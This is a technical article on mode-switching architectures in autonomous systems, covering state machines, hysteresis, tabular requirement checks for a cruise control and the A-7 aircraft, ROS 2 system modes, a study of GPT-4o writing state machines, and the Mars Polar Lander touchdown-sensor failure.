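# Mode-switching architectures for autonomous systems

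## What a mode is and how a system changes mode

A mode-switching architecture gives a machine or program several operating modes and a set of rules for switching between them. Aircraft autopilots, spacecraft landers, driverless cars and some software agents that run on language models use this design. Engineers choose it partly so that people around the machine who know the current mode, and the rules for leaving it, can work out roughly what the system will do next. How well they can do this depends on what the modes contain and what makes the system change between them.

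A mode is a named way of operating. Beggs and Tucker (2022), in *The dynamics of belief*, describe it as an independent component of a system with its own objectives, monitoring data and algorithms. The objectives are the results the mode should achieve, the data are the measurements it uses, and the algorithms turn those measurements into action. In a transition, control passes from one mode to another. Each transition has a guard, a condition that must hold before the transition can happen. Many guards contain a threshold, a number that a measurement has to cross. A component called the monitor checks the data and determines when a transition is due.

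### A delivery robot with three modes

For example, a small robot that carries parcels from a depot to nearby houses might have three modes. In travel mode, it drives to the address of an open order, which is one whose parcel it has not yet delivered. In wait mode, it stands still because no order is open. In recharge mode, it drives to its charger and fills its battery. The monitor reads the battery level and checks whether an order is open, and the table gives the next mode for every combination of the two.

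| Current mode | Battery 20% or less | Between 20% and 80%, order open | Between 20% and 80%, no order | 80% or more, order open | 80% or more, no order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Recharge | Travel | Wait | Travel | Wait |
| Wait | Recharge | Travel | Wait | Travel | Wait |
| Recharge | Recharge | Recharge | Recharge | Travel | Wait |

If the battery falls to 20% during a delivery, the robot switches to recharge mode. The order stays open, so at 80% the robot returns to travel mode and finishes the delivery. The guard on the transition from recharge to wait is "battery at 80% or more and no order open".

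The table describes a finite state machine, a model with a finite number of states and a list of the transitions between them. The machine is always in exactly one state, and here the states are the three modes. Every cell has exactly one entry, since an empty cell would mean the designer had not specified what happens in that situation, and two entries would leave the outcome undecided.

The rows for travel and wait are identical, so the inputs alone determine the next mode for a robot in either of those modes. The recharge row differs in the two middle columns. At 50% with an order open, a robot keeps travelling if it is in travel mode but keeps charging if it is in recharge mode. Sensor readings do not determine the robot's current mode, so the robot has to store it.

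### Chattering and hysteresis

That difference in the middle columns prevents chattering, which is rapid repeated switching between modes near a threshold. If both guards were set at 20%, the robot would drive to the charger at 20%, charge to 21% and leave, because the guard for travel would then hold. A minute later it would be back at 20% and turn round, and it could repeat this all day without delivering a parcel.

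The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) works through nearly the same case using behaviour trees, which are branching diagrams of a robot's tasks and the conditions for running them. Its first design has a single battery threshold of 20%, so the robot switches rapidly back and forth between charging and working. The corrected design keeps the robot on the charger until the battery reaches 100%. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020) finds the same fault with a threshold of 10%, and attributes it to the robot reacting to its battery level while charging, when it should not. One remedy is a stored variable, "recharging", which stays true until the battery is full. According to the paper, the drawback is that the rule for resetting this variable does not appear in the diagram, so a reader cannot tell from the diagram alone when charging ends.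 *A Behavior Tree-inspired programming language for autonomous agents* (2024) builds the solution into the programming language instead. A low battery interrupts the task, which resumes only after recharging is complete.

The delivery robot uses hysteresis, meaning that it has different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. It leaves for the charger at 20% and resumes work at 80%. The gap sets a minimum time between one trip to the charger and the next, because the battery must gain at least 60 percentage points and then lose 60 between two successive switches into recharge. If it gains at most *c* points a minute while charging and loses at most *d* a minute otherwise, this takes at least 60/*c* + 60/*d* minutes, or 90 minutes when *c* = 2 and *d* = 1. For a gap of *h* points the minimum is *h*/*c* + *h*/*d*, which is zero with a single threshold because *h* is zero. However, a wider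 gap keeps the robot out of service for longer during each charge.

Commercial and open-source robot systems also use separate battery levels for starting and ending a charge. According to the *battery level* page of Yarbo's manual, owners can set the yard robot to return to charge at 15% to 30% and to set out again at 50% to 80%, so the two levels are always at least 20 percentage points apart. OSRF's *Fleet Adapter Tutorial (Python)*, for software that coordinates fleets of robots, includes an example configuration in which robots stop operating below 10% and charge to 100%.

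### One mode, many states

A state is the complete set of values that describe a system at one moment. The *INCOSE Systems Engineering Handbook* (Walden et al., 2023) explains that the list of variables stays fixed while their values change, and that the current state and later inputs are enough to compute future states. For the delivery robot, the list would include its position, speed, battery level, open orders and current mode. When the robot rolls forward a metre, its state changes but its mode does not, so one mode covers many states.

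The word "state" causes confusion because the states of a finite state machine are usually much coarser than the states of the underlying data. Tockey (2026), in *The States and Modes debate*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, illustrates the two senses with a bank account. The account's rules name two conditions, normal and overdrawn. Balances of €400.00 and €400.01 are different data states, but the account responds to a €200 withdrawal in the same way in both. Each named condition is therefore an equivalence class, a set of data states in which the account responds in the same way to the next event.

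Grouping states like this loses information. In a reply that Tockey quotes, Peter Ladkin of the firm Causalis pointed out that the coarse machine is non-deterministic, because a withdrawal from a normal account may leave it normal or overdrawn, and the label alone doesn't determine which. Similarly, if the delivery robot is in travel and drives another kilometre, it may stay in travel or switch to recharge. An observer who knows only the mode can narrow down what comes next, but also needs the battery level to predict it.

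The name of a mode does not show how well the system is performing. Suppose a robot in travel mode is heading for a house when its wheels lose their grip on an icy slope and it slides backwards. Its objective is still to reach the house, but its capability, meaning what it can sense and do in that mode, has shrunk. A display reading "travel" would be correct about the mode and the objective but would not show the slide. *System Phases, Modes, and States* (Wasson, 2011) treats modes as abstract labels that people use to get something done with a machine, while the machine itself only responds to inputs with patterns of behaviour. Specifications can still tie the label to capability. *A Practical Approach to State and Mode Definitions* (Edwards, 2003) gives the example of a rule that counts a system as operational only when at least *n* of its *m* sensor subsystems are on-line. A similar guard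 condition for the robot, such as "wheels slipping for more than five seconds", would take it out of travel mode once it had lost the capability to travel.

### Continuous motion and exhaustive search

In a hybrid system, quantities change continuously within each mode, and the system moves between modes in discrete steps. *Introduction to hybrid systems* describes the theory as a combination of differential equations, for the physical part, with models such as finite state machines, for the software. The delivery robot's battery level *b* follows d*b*/d*t* = −*d* while it drives and d*b*/d*t* = *c* while it charges, and arriving at the charger replaces the first equation with the second. Alur, Grosu and colleagues model the walk of Sony's robot dog Aibo this way in *Compositional Modeling and Refinement for Hierarchical Hybrid Systems*. While a paw is on the ground, its height is constant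 and its horizontal position, measured from the shoulder, changes at −*v*, where *v* is the desired speed, because the body moves forward over the still paw. While the paw lifts, both coordinates change at 3*v*. A guard, which is a condition that permits a transition, lets the lift end when the paw has reached the step height. The model also has invariants, conditions that must remain true while a mode is active and that force control out of the mode when broken. For example, a paw must leave the ground mode when the preceding leg passes on the turn to lift.

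Model checking is an automatic search through every state a model can reach, to find any that violates a stated requirement. Suppose the delivery robot works along one road, at most 30 steps from its charger, and each step uses 1% of its battery. With 101 battery levels, 31 distances, three modes and an order either open or not, there are 18,786 possible states. The search starts with a fully charged robot at its charger and lists every state that could come next. It repeats this for each state on the list until it finds no new ones. If the requirement is that the battery never runs out away from the charger, the search finds a violation. The robot makes deliveries at 30 steps, then at 5, then at 30 again, which uses 80% of the battery. It then switches to recharge as the table prescribes, but runs out of battery ten steps short of the charger, because the threshold for recharging is too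 low for a range of 30 steps. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* attaches the same condition to its own design, whose guarantee holds only if the robot stays close enough to return on 20%. Limiting the robot to 19 steps from its charger would remove the violation.

The result of such a search depends on the accuracy of the model. If a worn battery loses 2% per step and the model assumes a different rate, the result may not hold for the real robot. Runtime verification, a related method, checks the real machine while it works, but it covers only the run in progress. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) applies it to a service robot with two requirements. The battery reading must never fall below 20%, and whenever it falls below 30% on the way to a destination, the robot must eventually go to the charging station. A single reading can show that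 the first requirement has been violated, but a violation of the second is harder to detect by watching, since a robot that has not yet gone to the station might still go.

### The dispute over the word "mode"

Systems engineers have never agreed on how modes and states differ. Wasson surveyed the definitions in 2011 and found a handbook that placed modes inside states and a safety guide that did the reverse. He also quoted MIL-STD-498, a cancelled US military standard that called the distinction "arbitrary" and let authors use either word or nest one in the other. *Operational Mode (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, still defines an operational mode by its active functions and adds "same as state".

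The handbook of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) defines a state as an observable and measurable attribute that characterises the system's current condition, and a mode as a distinct operating capability. The argument over the two terms broke out again on the System Safety mailing list on 19 May 2026. Les Chambers, who had spent ten years on control systems for chemical plants, wanted the word "mode" "banished from the face of the Earth" (Chambers, 2026, *The States and Modes debate*). He complained that the handbook treats state and mode as different things without distinguishing them, which goes too far given that it defines both.

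Chambers then made a stricter request, for a list of attributes that a mode has and a state lacks, and he doubted that one exists. He defined a state as a condition that depends on variables, inputs and history and determines how the system responds to its inputs. He argued that if an engineer can model, verify and run a mode with ordinary state-machine logic, then a mode is structurally a state. He saw no need for a second word for a larger unit with states inside it, because David Harel's Statecharts, a graphical notation for state machines, had long provided for states within states. He also considered the distinction a safety issue. In a reactor fed with ethylene oxide, excess unreacted oxide can explode and kill people well beyond the plant, so Chambers argued that alarms and changes of state there must each have a single unambiguous name.

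Ladkin (2026) wrote that modes have been essential when talking about autopilots ever since an analysis of the Airbus A320 introduced the term "mode confusion" 30 years ago. The term refers to a pilot's mistaken belief about which mode the autopilot is in or what it will do. Chambers attributed this usage to pilots' colloquial speech, but Ladkin replied that it is architecturally clear and appears in the aircraft's technical system description. He accepted that the specification of an autopilot's functioning is a finite state machine, but denied that "mode" and "state" are synonyms.

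Ladkin's messages are brief and do not give the definition that Chambers wanted. A fuller case appears in a 2007 post in a pilots' forum thread, *TAM A320 crash at Congonhas, Brazil*, whose author signs as PBL and writes from Bielefeld, which fits Ladkin's initials and city. PBL writes that a mode exists wherever the same control action has different effects in different environments. A Boeing 767, for example, has a ground mode and an air mode, because an interlock prevents reverse thrust in flight even if the pilot commands it. PBL argues that designers use modes to control the complexity of the state space. In another post, PBL suggests a test in which readers look at the small separate state machines in the A320's braking logic, spend 15 minutes studying the single large machine that results from combining them, and then try to draw the large one from memory. PBL predicts that most people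 will get it wrong, and adds that a pilot would have to use it in real time. PBL grants that modes are awful in desktop software, where users are untrained and the functions are open-ended.

Chambers's plants support this argument better than they support his. In his last message, he describes up to five state machines running in parallel in a plant. Each had around ten conditions, which the operators called "steps". Combined into one machine, they would have had as many as 100,000 conditions, but operators could read the status of the whole plant from three to five step numbers. These steps served the purpose that PBL gives to modes.

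Chambers is right that a mode contains nothing a state machine cannot express, and Ladkin does not dispute it. A second word is still useful in practice because operators need the coarse label while engineers need the full set of values. Tockey's bank account example shows that "state" is already used for both, so dropping "mode" would not remove that ambiguity. Statecharts do not settle it either, since Tockey cites a 1994 comparison that found 19 significantly different ways to interpret them. Chambers softened his position on 20 May, when he told Ladkin he could go on calling a mode a mode, and a day later he proposed that each field pick one of the two words and keep to it.

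### Why designers use modes

Modes let engineers build and test a system in parts. An engineer can test whether the delivery robot docks properly and stops charging at 80% without sending out a parcel. Alur and colleagues prove a general version of this for their modelling language. Their result applies when an engineer replaces one mode with another that has the same entry points, exit points and shared variables. If all the new mode's externally visible behaviour was also possible in the old mode, then all the new design's visible behaviour was also possible in the old design. The engineer has to check only the mode that changed. Modes also help with writing specifications. Edwards notes that the required performance of a sensor, for example, can differ from one search mode to the next.

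The list of transitions also limits which mode can come next. Aibo's walking mode contains four smaller modes, for a paw on the ground, rising, swinging forward and coming down. Twelve transitions are possible among four modes, but the normal walk uses only four, in a fixed cycle, so a paw that is swinging forward will come down next unless something interrupts the walk. Similarly, under the delivery robot's table, a robot in recharge at 50% will not leave for an urgent order, even if the parcel holds medicine. A hospital might well object to this rule, and it can check the table before buying the robot.

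Modes give operators a quick way to assess a system. *States and Modes* (2019), a paper for a space-engineering congress, argues that this is the only reason to have states and modes, and that they do not benefit the system itself. The result of Alur and colleagues suggests that modes also help the people who build the system. The 2019 paper is more persuasive on the difficulties of using modes. It reports that engineers find it very hard to keep modes consistent between a system and its parts, and that inconsistencies can lead to mission-critical events.

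Testing each mode separately leaves the transitions between them untested. In the single-threshold version of the delivery robot, travel and recharge each work well alone, but the pair of guards between them causes chattering, which an engineer who tested one mode at a time would never see. Electropedia's *mode* entry, in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, specifies that a transition belongs to neither of the modes it connects. When a transition takes time, as when a car moves out to overtake, some designers give it a joint mode, in which both neighbouring modes are relevant at once.

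## Writing modes down and checking them: a cruise control and a mobile robot

The delivery robot's transition table has 15 cells, so a careful reader can check it by eye. The flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft, has 48 modes, and its mode tables run to hundreds of rows. *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems* (Heninger, 1980) describes a method for writing such tables that engineers at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed in the late 1970s. The method later became known as SCR, for Software Cost Reduction.

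The laboratory wanted to rebuild the A-7's navigation and weapons program, but nobody had an accurate description of what the program had to do. The team could answer some questions only by experimenting with the existing software. It condensed several shelves of papers into one 500-page document, which took about seventeen person-months. An early version described the program's functions in prose, but the team switched to tables because specific answers were hard to find in the prose and gaps and inconsistencies went unnoticed.

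Heninger treats modes as equivalence classes of system states, the same idea as in Tockey's bank account example. The program's functions differ more between modes than within one, so they are simpler to describe mode by mode. A pilot who reports a fault is also more likely to remember the mode than the values of a dozen variables.

The notation separates conditions from events. A condition, such as "the aircraft is airborne", holds for a stretch of time. An event is the instant at which a condition changes. @T(*c*) means that *c* becomes true, and @F(*c*) that it becomes false. If *c* is the value before the change and *c*′ the value after, @T(*c*) is ¬*c* ∧ *c*′. A guard often combines an event with a condition. For example, the A-7 changes from one navigation mode to another when it passes 70° latitude, or when the pilot turns a certain switch to "inertial" while the Doppler radar is in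 use.

### The cruise-control table

Researchers often try out the method on a cruise control with four modes. In *Analyzing Tabular and State-Transition Requirements Specifications in PVS*, Owre, Rushby and Shankar (1995) take their version from earlier work by Joanne Atlee and John Gannon. They concede that it doesn't resemble any real cruise control, but use it because other groups have studied it.

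In Off, the car's ignition is off. In Inactive, the ignition is on but the cruise control is off. In Cruise, the system controls the car's speed. In Override, the cruise control is still on but the driver controls the speed. "Too fast" means faster than the system can control. The table gives the corrected version in words instead of symbols.

| Current mode | Event | Conditions that hold before and after | Next mode |
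|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Ignition goes on | None | Inactive |
| Inactive | Ignition goes off | None | Off |
| Inactive | Lever moves to "activate" | Engine running, not too fast, brake off | Cruise |
| Cruise | Ignition goes off | None | Off |
| Cruise | Engine stops | Ignition on | Inactive |
| Cruise | Car becomes too fast | None | Inactive |
| Cruise | Brake goes on | Engine running, not too fast | Override |
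| Cruise | Lever moves to "deactivate" | Engine running, not too fast | Override |
| Override | Ignition goes off | None | Off |
| Override | Engine stops | Ignition on | Inactive |
| Override | Lever moves to "activate" | Engine running, not too fast, brake off | Cruise |
| Override | Lever moves to "resume" | Engine running, not too fast, brake off | Cruise |

If no row applies, the mode stays as it is.

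### Three checks

The first check, disjointness, ensures that no event can lead to two different modes. For any two rows with the same current mode and different next modes, it requires that *g*₁ ∧ *g*₂ is always false, where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the guards of the two rows.

Suppose someone deletes "not too fast" from the row for the "deactivate" lever. A driver going downhill might then move the lever at the moment the car becomes too fast. One row leads to Inactive and another to Override. The driver would notice the difference later, because "resume" works from Override but not from Inactive. The disjointness check compares the two rows and reports that both guards can hold at once.

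The original table had this fault. Owre and colleagues entered it into PVS, a program for writing specifications and proving theorems about them. PVS turns the check into a statement to prove for each mode with more than one way out. It proved the statement for Inactive but failed to prove those for Cruise and Override. The unfinished proof for Cruise showed the case in which the car starts going too fast as the lever moves to "deactivate". PVS also found that when the ignition and the engine go off together, the original table allows both Off and Inactive.

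Whether the first of these overlaps counts as an error depends on whether two inputs can change in the same step. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (1996), assume that exactly one input changes at each step, so the lever and the speed never change together and the overlap disappears. Owre and colleagues let several inputs change in one step. This is safer for a controller that samples its inputs periodically, since two changes can occur between samples. In their model, the overlap between ignition and engine remains under either assumption, because a single variable records both.

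The second check, coverage, requires that some entry applies in every case. For a list of conditions *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the statement *c*₁ ∨ *c*₂ ∨ … ∨ *c*ₙ must always be true. Suppose a separate table sets the throttle in Cruise, with one entry for a speed below the chosen speed and one for a speed above it. The check would report the missing case, where the speeds are equal. In SCR, this kind of table is called a condition table because it gives an output for each combination of mode and condition. The coverage check is of little use for a mode transition table, because the rule "otherwise stay in the same mode" fills every gap. The rule keeps the table short, but it also makes a row the designer forgot indistinguishable from a deliberate choice to stay in the same mode.

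The third check, reachability, starts from the first mode and follows the rows. Off leads to Inactive, Inactive to Cruise and Cruise to Override, so all four modes pass. Without the row from Inactive to Cruise, the check would report both Cruise and Override as unreachable, since the only other ways into Cruise start in Override. The check is fast because it uses only the modes each row connects. It doesn't test whether the events on those rows can ever happen.

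### A property in temporal logic

A table can pass all three checks and still describe a dangerous car. To find out, an engineer has to state what the car should never do. One of five properties that Owre and colleagues test, following Atlee and Gannon, says that in Cruise the engine is running, the car is not too fast, the brake is off and the lever is not at "deactivate". In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time, it reads:

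AG(mode = Cruise → running ∧ ¬too fast ∧ ¬brake ∧ ¬deactivate)

"AG" means "in every state, along every possible run". Linear temporal logic, which describes one run at a time, uses the sign □ ("always") for the same purpose. This requirement is a safety property in the technical sense. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar, 2010) explains that a finite piece of a run is enough to show that such a property has been violated. Here, one moment in Cruise with the brake on would be enough.

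A model checker tests the property by exhaustive search, as described for the delivery robot. The engine has three conditions (off, ignition on, running), the lever has three positions, and the brake and the speed condition are each true or false. That makes 36 combinations of inputs and, with four modes, 144 states. The search starts in Off with the ignition off. The inputs depend on the driver and the road, so any of the 36 combinations may come next, and the table then determines the next mode.

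The property failed on a version of the table that had already passed the disjointness check. That version lacked the words "not too fast" in the three rows that lead into Cruise. Suppose the driver uses the pedal to go past the limit while the system is in Inactive, then moves the lever to "activate". The engine is running and the brake is off, so Cruise takes over at a speed it can't control.

The driver also can't easily stop it. The row that should end Cruise at high speed applies only when the car *becomes* too fast, and the car is already too fast. The brake row requires the car to be "not too fast" both before and after the brake goes on, so pressing the brake leaves the system in Cruise. Even after the car has slowed, the driver must release the brake and press it again. In the original table, the brake row had no conditions, so pressing the brake would have ended Cruise at once.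 The repair for the overlap therefore made the other fault worse, and none of the table checks could detect this.

Another of the five properties failed for a different reason. It required that in Inactive, either the engine is not running or the lever is not at "activate". But if the ignition, the engine and the lever all change in one step while the system is in Off, it can enter Inactive with the engine running and the lever at "activate". Owre and colleagues judged that the table was right and they had stated the property badly. They replaced it with a more careful one from Atlee, which the model checker proved. A failed check shows that two descriptions disagree, and a person has to decide which to change.

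A third error appears in the PVS-language version that they print beside the corrected table. Its two rows from Cruise to Override require the car to *stay too fast*, where the table requires it to stay not too fast. Taken literally, the PVS version would keep Cruise active when the driver brakes at ordinary speed. It still passes the table checks because the rows don't overlap and each mode is reachable. Testing the safety property above would reveal the error, but they do not report repeating that test after the correction.

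Few engineers want to write temporal logic, so NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write requirements in restricted English and translates these into formulas. A requirement has slots for a scope, a condition, a component, a timing and a response, and the scope is often a mode. The cruise-control property could be written as "In cruise mode the speed_controller shall always satisfy running & !too_fast & !brake & !deactivate", where "!" means "not". Other scopes cover the time before a mode, after it or outside it. "Only in" forbids the response outside the mode, whereas "in cruise mode the controller shall control the throttle" permits the controller to move the throttle in Override as well. FRET displays a diagram and an explanation of each requirement, so engineers can check that the formula means what they intended.

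### What the checks found in the A-7 tables

Heitmeyer and colleagues ran an automated checker on a revised version of the A-7 document. Two teams had already reviewed it by hand: computer scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory, including one who co-wrote the paper, and the engineers who maintained the flight program.

| | Condition tables | Mode transition tables |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 36 | 3 |
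| Rows | 98 | 700 |
| Checks | Coverage and disjointness | Disjointness |
| Problems reported | 19 | 57 |
| Computing time for these checks | 30 seconds | 170 seconds |

With another 45 seconds for checking the notation, the whole analysis took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time.

In the condition tables, 17 of the 19 reports were real errors, and all 17 were missing cases. Nine came from a variable with three possible values, where the tables had no entry for the third. Three came from tables that nobody had updated after the number of steering phases went from three to four. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that reviewers miss such errors more often than overlaps because they can see both overlapping conditions in the table, but must know from another source that a missing value exists.

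The checker compared 4,319 pairs of guards in the mode tables and found 57 overlaps, 54 of them in the table for weapons modes. In one of the other three, which concerned navigation, the table allowed two different next modes when the Doppler radar came on between 70° and 80° latitude and certain other conditions held.

A few of the 57 may not be real errors, because Heitmeyer and colleagues think they involve events that can't happen in practice. They also do not report how many of the errors affected the aircraft. The document described software that was already flying, so the program may not share the document's gaps. The result is strong evidence that people overlook this kind of mistake, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the mistakes were.

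Checking by hand is also expensive. Reviewers certifying the shutdown software of Canada's Darlington nuclear plant checked tables for the same simple properties, in documents that weighed 40 kilograms. The whole effort cost more than $40 million. David Parnas, a software engineer who pioneered the tables, observed that these checks took time away from harder questions about safety.

### Systems with many components

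Ten components with four modes each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of modes, and an eleventh would raise the number above four million. Using a separate table for each set of modes keeps the description short. The A-7's three sets contain 18, 7 and 23 modes, so the tables describe 48 modes, whereas a single combined table would need up to 2,898. However, checking one table at a time cannot reveal that modes which are harmless alone are harmful in combination.

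Owre and colleagues give an example from an autopilot. One function controls the rate of climb and another captures a chosen altitude. Each can be off, armed or on, which makes nine combinations. An added rule requires that both functions are on together or neither is, and that they are never both armed, which leaves four combinations. To test whether the rule excluded too much, they used the model checker to see if the autopilot could still reach a state with both functions on, and found that it could.

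For larger systems, searching every combination can become impossible. *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues, 1998) deals with this by removing detail that doesn't affect the property being checked. The model checker Spin could then search the smaller model, and it found a real safety defect.

Designers can also name the few combinations they want. *System Modes*, by Nordmann, Lange and Martín Rico, describes a package that does this for ROS 2, a widely used set of software for building robots. A ROS 2 robot runs many separate programs, called nodes. In the package, a mode of a node is a set of parameter values. For example, the node that drives the wheels has a top speed of 0.4 metres per second in its default mode and 0.1 in its slow mode. A mode of the whole system lists the mode of each part,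 and a part can be a group of nodes. One text file holds all these definitions.

When another program requests a system mode, the package works down this hierarchy, setting the mode of each group, then of each node, then the parameters. To determine the current mode, it works back up. A group is only a name for several nodes and has no program of its own to report its mode, so the package reads the nodes' parameters, works out each node's mode, and from these infers the actual mode of the system. Nordmann and colleagues verified with an analysis tool that their inference rules are complete and consistent, which is equivalent to passing the coverage and disjointness checks.

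The package compares the actual mode with the target mode, the one last requested. If they differ, it looks for a rule that fits, such as "if the target is normal but the laser node has failed, make degraded the new target". If no rule fits, it tries to restore the old target.

Nordmann and colleagues tried this on a mobile robot that navigates indoors with a 360° laser scanner. When the laser failed, a supervising program requested the degraded mode. The robot then estimated distances from a camera with a 58° view, drove more slowly to avoid hitting obstacles while turning, and relied more on measurements of its own movement to work out its position. A low battery led to an energy-saving mode, which also slowed the robot. They describe the laser case as a demonstration on a real robot and give no success rates.

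The "actual" mode here is the software's configuration, so a laser node that runs with the right parameters but measures the wrong distances would still count as normal.

Engineers at the French company Thales address the same problem earlier, during design. In *Modeling system modes, states, configurations with Arcadia and Capella*, Bonnet, Voirin and colleagues (2017) describe a design method, Arcadia, and its software, Capella. They distinguish modes from states by what causes a change. A change of mode usually follows from a decision, whereas a state, such as "failed" or "tank empty", is something that happens to the system. This is one attribute of the kind Chambers asked for, though Bonnet and colleagues offer it only as a definition for their own method.

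A configuration lists which functions and components are active or inactive in a mode or state. A situation is a logical combination of modes and states that may occur together, such as "(mode 1 and state 1) or (mode 2 and state 2)". For each situation, the engineer merges the configurations and looks for contradictions.

Suppose a drone can be taking off, cruising, working on site, returning or landing, and can independently be silent or communicating. Its landing configuration requires the radio link to the ground, and its silent configuration excludes that link. Each configuration is sensible alone, but merging them for a silent landing shows that the link is both required and excluded. The designers then have to change one of the modes or forbid the combination.

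In 2017 the method's rules for merging were still under study, and the software for it was an experimental add-on. Engineers also have to choose which situations to examine, a limit that more software wouldn't remove. A model checker covers every combination in its model but may run out of time or memory. Capella avoids that problem by leaving out most combinations, which may include a dangerous one.

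### Language models that write state machines

All these checks need a table or a model, and writing one is slow. In *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (March 2026), Nguena Timo, Rodriguez and Avellaneda tested whether a language model can do it. They generated random state machines with five inputs and two outputs, and a program described each machine in English, with one sentence per transition and varied phrasing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then had to turn each description back into a table, which the researchers compared with the original.

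They ran several rounds with 30 machines of each size. With the first prompt, 1 to 5 of the 30 tables for five-state machines contained an error per round. For ten-state machines, 7 did in one round and 9 in another. With a different prompt, the numbers rose to 15 of 30 and 26 of 30. The paper presents the second prompt as a test of robustness to changes in wording, and these figures suggest that the model's accuracy was not robust to them. The results include only one case with 25 states, which was correct.

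The model got most transitions right. A ten-state machine has 50 transitions, and the model averaged 1.1 errors per machine in the round that counted errors by type. But a single wrong transition makes a machine faulty, and whether a check can find an error depends on its type.

| Error | Average per ten-state machine | Which check would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing transition | 0.43 | Coverage |
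| Wrong next state | 0.33 | Usually none |
| Wrong output | 0.27 | None |
| Extra transition | 0.07 | Disjointness |

The three checks would therefore miss more than half of the errors. A table with a wrong next state is usually still complete and free of overlaps, so finding the mistake requires comparing the table with the intended behaviour.

Repairs had the same problem. When Nguena Timo and colleagues told GPT-4o exactly which transitions were wrong, it corrected every machine, but this requires someone to already know the right answer. When they gave it only examples of inputs with the correct outputs, it repaired the one faulty five-state machine and none of the seven ten-state ones. With one long test sequence per attempt, it repaired two of five. The most practical method used an algorithm instead of the language model for repairs. The algorithm listed plausible corrections, and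 an expert specified what the machine should output for chosen inputs until one candidate remained. This method repaired every machine, but needed up to 89 answers from the expert for one with ten states. In 16 cases, the researchers had themselves added the right transitions to the list of candidates, which guaranteed success.

GPT-4o is well behind the models available in 2026, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models' performance. The task was also easier than real work in that the descriptions contained a clear sentence for every transition. The reviewers of the A-7 document faced requirements that left cases out, and a perfect translation of those requirements would have reproduced the gaps.

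### From the table to the road

Every check in this section treats the words in a guard as true or false, regardless of how the system determines which. In a real car, for example, the table entry "The car becomes too fast" depends on a reading from a speed sensor. The formal model of Heitmeyer and colleagues distinguishes the real quantity, such as water pressure in a reactor, from the sensor data about it. The tables for a whole system describe the real quantities under ideal conditions and leave timing and measurement error to a separate specification. A proof about the tables therefore applies to the machine only to the extent that its sensors are accurate.

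The cruise control also shows how an assumption about the world can enter a proof. The row for switching off the ignition overlaps the row for becoming too fast. Atlee and Gannon argued that both can't happen at once, because the engine must be running for the car to be too fast. Owre and colleagues added this to their model as an axiom, and PVS then proved that no guards overlap. But a car rolling down a steep hill with its engine off can also become too fast. PVS accepts axioms without checking them, so the proof did not test this assumption.

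Heninger's team tried to collect such assumptions by listing facts about the A-7 that they thought would always be true. The engineers who maintained the aircraft's software reviewed the list and rejected all but four of the facts.

A designer can put a test of the sensor into the guard. The A-7 document defines a velocity reading as reasonable if it is below 1,440 feet per second and differs by less than 50 feet per second from the reading 0.2 seconds earlier. This test catches a sudden jump, but a sensor stuck at 600 feet per second would pass it for the whole flight. False readings can be plausible, as they were when two Mars landers changed mode at the wrong moment.

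## Two Mars landers that changed mode on false readings

A Mars landing is a fixed sequence of modes. In entry mode, a heat shield slows the craft in the upper atmosphere. In parachute mode, the craft drops the heat shield and, if it has legs, unfolds them. In powered descent, it releases the parachute and brakes with its engines, then turns them off at touchdown. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, an external event, a calculation or an elapsed time triggers each step, and the craft cannot pause to check its data.

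A delivery robot that leaves travel mode too early can go back to it, but a lander cannot return to its previous mode because most transitions discard the equipment that mode needed. It cannot reattach a heat shield or repack a parachute. Engines can in principle restart, but a lander that loses thrust 40 metres up hits the ground in a little over two seconds. Radio signals take minutes to reach Earth, so controllers cannot correct a wrong transition either.

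### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Contact ended as planned shortly before entry, and the lander never sent another signal. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, traces the probable cause of the loss to the software that detected touchdown.

Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, and two consecutive "on" readings from any one leg counted as a touchdown. The engines then had to stop within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over.

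The sensors also tended to produce a brief false signal when the legs sprang open. In tests, it lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. Between those lengths, a signal of *t* milliseconds covers two readings with probability (*t* − 10)/10 if its timing is random. The most realistic tests used a lander built for a 2001 mission, at Martian temperatures. The signals on its three legs lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second, so each test had one long enough to count as a touchdown whatever its timing.

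JPL reconstructs the descent as follows:

1. At about 1,500 metres, with the lander still on its parachute, the legs opened. At least one sensor gave a false signal, and the software set a stored variable for that leg, the "indicator state", to true.
2. The signal faded within a few hundredths of a second, but no line of code set the variable back to false.
3. About a minute later, the radar detected a height of 40 metres and the software enabled touchdown sensing. It first tested the sensors, to exclude any that were stuck at "on". By then they all read "off", so they passed.
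4. The software checked three conditions: indicator state true, sensor healthy, sensing enabled. All three held, so it shut down the engines.

The lander was then 40 metres above the ground and falling at 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity at 3.7 m/s², it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second, about nine times the planned 2.4.

Nobody observed this, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board had "little doubt" about the cause but could not rule out others. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, its chair, Casani (2000), listed six other plausible failures, including a landing site that no lander could survive and a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid. The tests are strong evidence that the software would have stopped the engines at 40 metres, but they cannot show that the lander was still working at that height.

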